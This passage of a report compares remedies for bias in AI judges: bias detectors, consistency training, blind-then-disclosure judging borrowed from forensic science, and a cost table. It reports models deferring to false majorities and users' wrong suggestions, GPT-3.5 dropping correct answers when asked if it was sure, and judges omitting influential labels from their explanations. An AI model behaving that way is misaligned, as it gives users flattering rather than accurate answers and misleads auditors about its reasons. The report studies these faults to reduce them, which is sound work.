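Part of this gain doesn't come from removing bias, though. The reported counts imply that Llama-3.1-70B was right on 65.8% of the pairs when the prompt didn't mention a majority, so the false majority had barely lowered its accuracy. Three of the eight judges were more accurate with both the false majority and the detector than with neither. The detector's comparison of the answers may have helped them, or, since the majority was always wrong, a warning about following it may have worked as a hint. GPT-4o is a more typical case. The false majority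 lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 51.8%, and the detector raised it to 58.8%, recovering about half of the loss.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the detector would wrongly flag a useful majority, using a set of pairs in which the majority was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels kept misclassifying the verdicts on these pairs, while one trained on written analyses remained reliable. This is encouraging evidence that a remedy can distinguish useful social information from misleading cues. However, the test measured the detector's diagnosis, not the judge's final accuracy, and the study didn't include author prestige. Checking a verdict took 6.6 seconds on average and cost about a quarter of a cent.

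### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added a user's suggestion that one option was right, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. This requires no answer key, because the target is the model's own blind answer. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right and the model had no reason to learn to avoid it.

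The study measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the trained cue, this excess fell from 23% to 3%. Across eight other biases not included in the training, the average fell from 43% to 27%, while a model given extra training without cues averaged 38%. When two answers swapped places, inconsistency fell only from 51% to 49%. Consistency training can't target that bias directly, because no prompt can present two answers without an order.

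Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. After training, Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. The models' accuracy on the same exam without suggestions changed by about one point. When they trained Gemini on GPT-3.5's old answers instead of its own, its accuracy without suggestions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, so an operator should record new blind verdicts from each judge.

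The training may also have suppressed some useful information. On tasks where GPT-3.5 had to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text exactly, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and they tested only wrong suggestions. Neither study measured whether a trained model still defers to a user who knows the answer. Researchers did make a comparable measurement for the training against repeated tables described earlier, and that model kept most of its preference for government information.

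Neither study trained a judge to ignore prestige. An operator who tried would need to choose carefully which cues the judge should ignore. Training it to give its blind verdict regardless of the author's record would also teach it to disregard retractions. To prevent this, the training set could include some examples in which a retraction notice should change the verdict.

### A blind verdict before disclosure

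Two-stage judging lets the judge use metadata but records the difference it makes. The judge gives a blind verdict, reads the metadata, and then either keeps the verdict or revises it and gives a reason.

The idea comes from forensic science. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may find matching details in a smudged print from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield.

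Under a 2008 procedure called sequential unmasking, examiners document the evidence from the scene before they see the suspect's sample. They may then change their analysis without limit, provided they document the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) argues that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, also requires examiners to state their confidence before they see the suspect's sample, and restricts later changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. If an examiner wants to change a judgment made with high confidence, the laboratory might ask another examiner for a blind review or forbid the change. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for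 using an expanded version in real cases.

The order of disclosure matters too. *Biased and Biasing* recommends starting with the most objective and least biasing information, so a detective should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony. Similarly, an AI judge should see a retraction notice before the name of a university. The name may not be worth disclosing at all, because a judge can check a statistical analysis without knowing where its author works, whereas a fingerprint examiner can't do the job without the suspect's sample.

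For the paper on hospital admissions, the judge could give separate scores for the analysis and for the credibility of the data, with its confidence in each. The operator saves these scores where the judge can't alter them. The judge then learns that the author has had three papers retracted for invented data. It may lower the credibility score if it names this fact and explains why it matters. A program rejects any change to the analysis score, because the retractions don't affect whether the method is right. The program also sends large changes in the credibility score to a person.

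Two studies of AI judges come close to testing this. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the correct labels after a first verdict, but that verdict wasn't blind because the judges had already been given false labels. *Jagged Judges* describes a test that records a first verdict and then challenges it with mild doubt, a counterargument, an expert's authority or an invented consensus, either once or over ten turns. The test measures resistance to pressure, so it can't show whether true and relevant metadata improves a second verdict. Christian and Mazor's blinded copies supplied a blind verdict, but the main model had already been given the hidden fact when it received that verdict.

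The judge's first score could also anchor its second, even when the new information is important. Earlier scores acted as anchors in some of Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests.

The opposite risk is that the judge treats a second request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Before Chua and colleagues' training, GPT-3.5 abandoned half of its correct answers when a user just asked whether it was sure. Something similar may have happened in Tapwal and colleagues' test. Mistral always picked summary 1, whether the labels it saw at the start were correct or reversed. But when it saw the correct labels after judging with reversed ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts. The correct labels alone don't explain these changes, since Mistral never picked summary 2 when it saw them from the start.

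A fair test of two-stage judging therefore needs a control group in which the judge is asked to confirm its verdict without learning anything new. If 15% of verdicts changed after disclosure and 11% changed in the control group, the metadata would account for only about 4 percentage points. To detect anchoring, another group could judge with the metadata in a new session, without seeing the blind verdict. If the correct verdicts are known, the operator could also count how many revisions corrected an error and how many introduced one.

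The judge's stated reasons are less reliable than these counts because judges often omit an influential label from their explanations. A log of which fields changed which authors' scores would be more useful to an auditor.

### Comparing the options

The table shows how many model calls one verdict requires. It excludes human work, such as redacting papers or collecting the known outcomes needed for recalibration.

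| Option | What it removes | What it keeps | Calls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The whole field, true or false | The text and task context | 1 | The judge recognizes the author, or needed the field |
| Instruction to ignore the field | Part of its effect, at best | The field itself | 1 | Verdicts move further from the blind ones |
| Consistency check | Nothing, since it only measures | Everything | 2 to 4, plus repeats | A consistent but inaccurate judge passes |
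| Averaging over swapped labels, for pairs | Equal and opposite label effects | The preference based on the texts | 2, or 4 with both orders | The effect depends on content, or verdicts end in ties |
| Averaging over substitute labels, for single items | Differences between authors' real labels | A bonus common to all items | 1 per label | The common bonus pushes items over a fixed cutoff |
| Blinded copy | Most of the field's effect | The field, for the main judge | 2 | The redaction is poor, or the judge overrides the copy |
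| Recalibration | Errors that past outcomes reveal | The informative part of a label | 1, after fitting | The past outcomes contain the same bias |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Most label effects on near-equal pairs | Evidence that the judge can quote | Up to 3 | The judge may call real differences ties |
| Bias detector | Some of the verdicts it flags | Majority opinions that the answers support | 2, or at least 3 after a warning | It misses a bias or objects to a sound verdict |
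| Consistency training | Most of the trained cue's effect | The judge's blind verdicts, including wrong ones | 1, after training | The judge also ignores useful cues |
| Two-stage judging | Metadata from the first verdict | Metadata for the second, and a record of changes | 2 | The first verdict anchors the second, or asking again causes changes |
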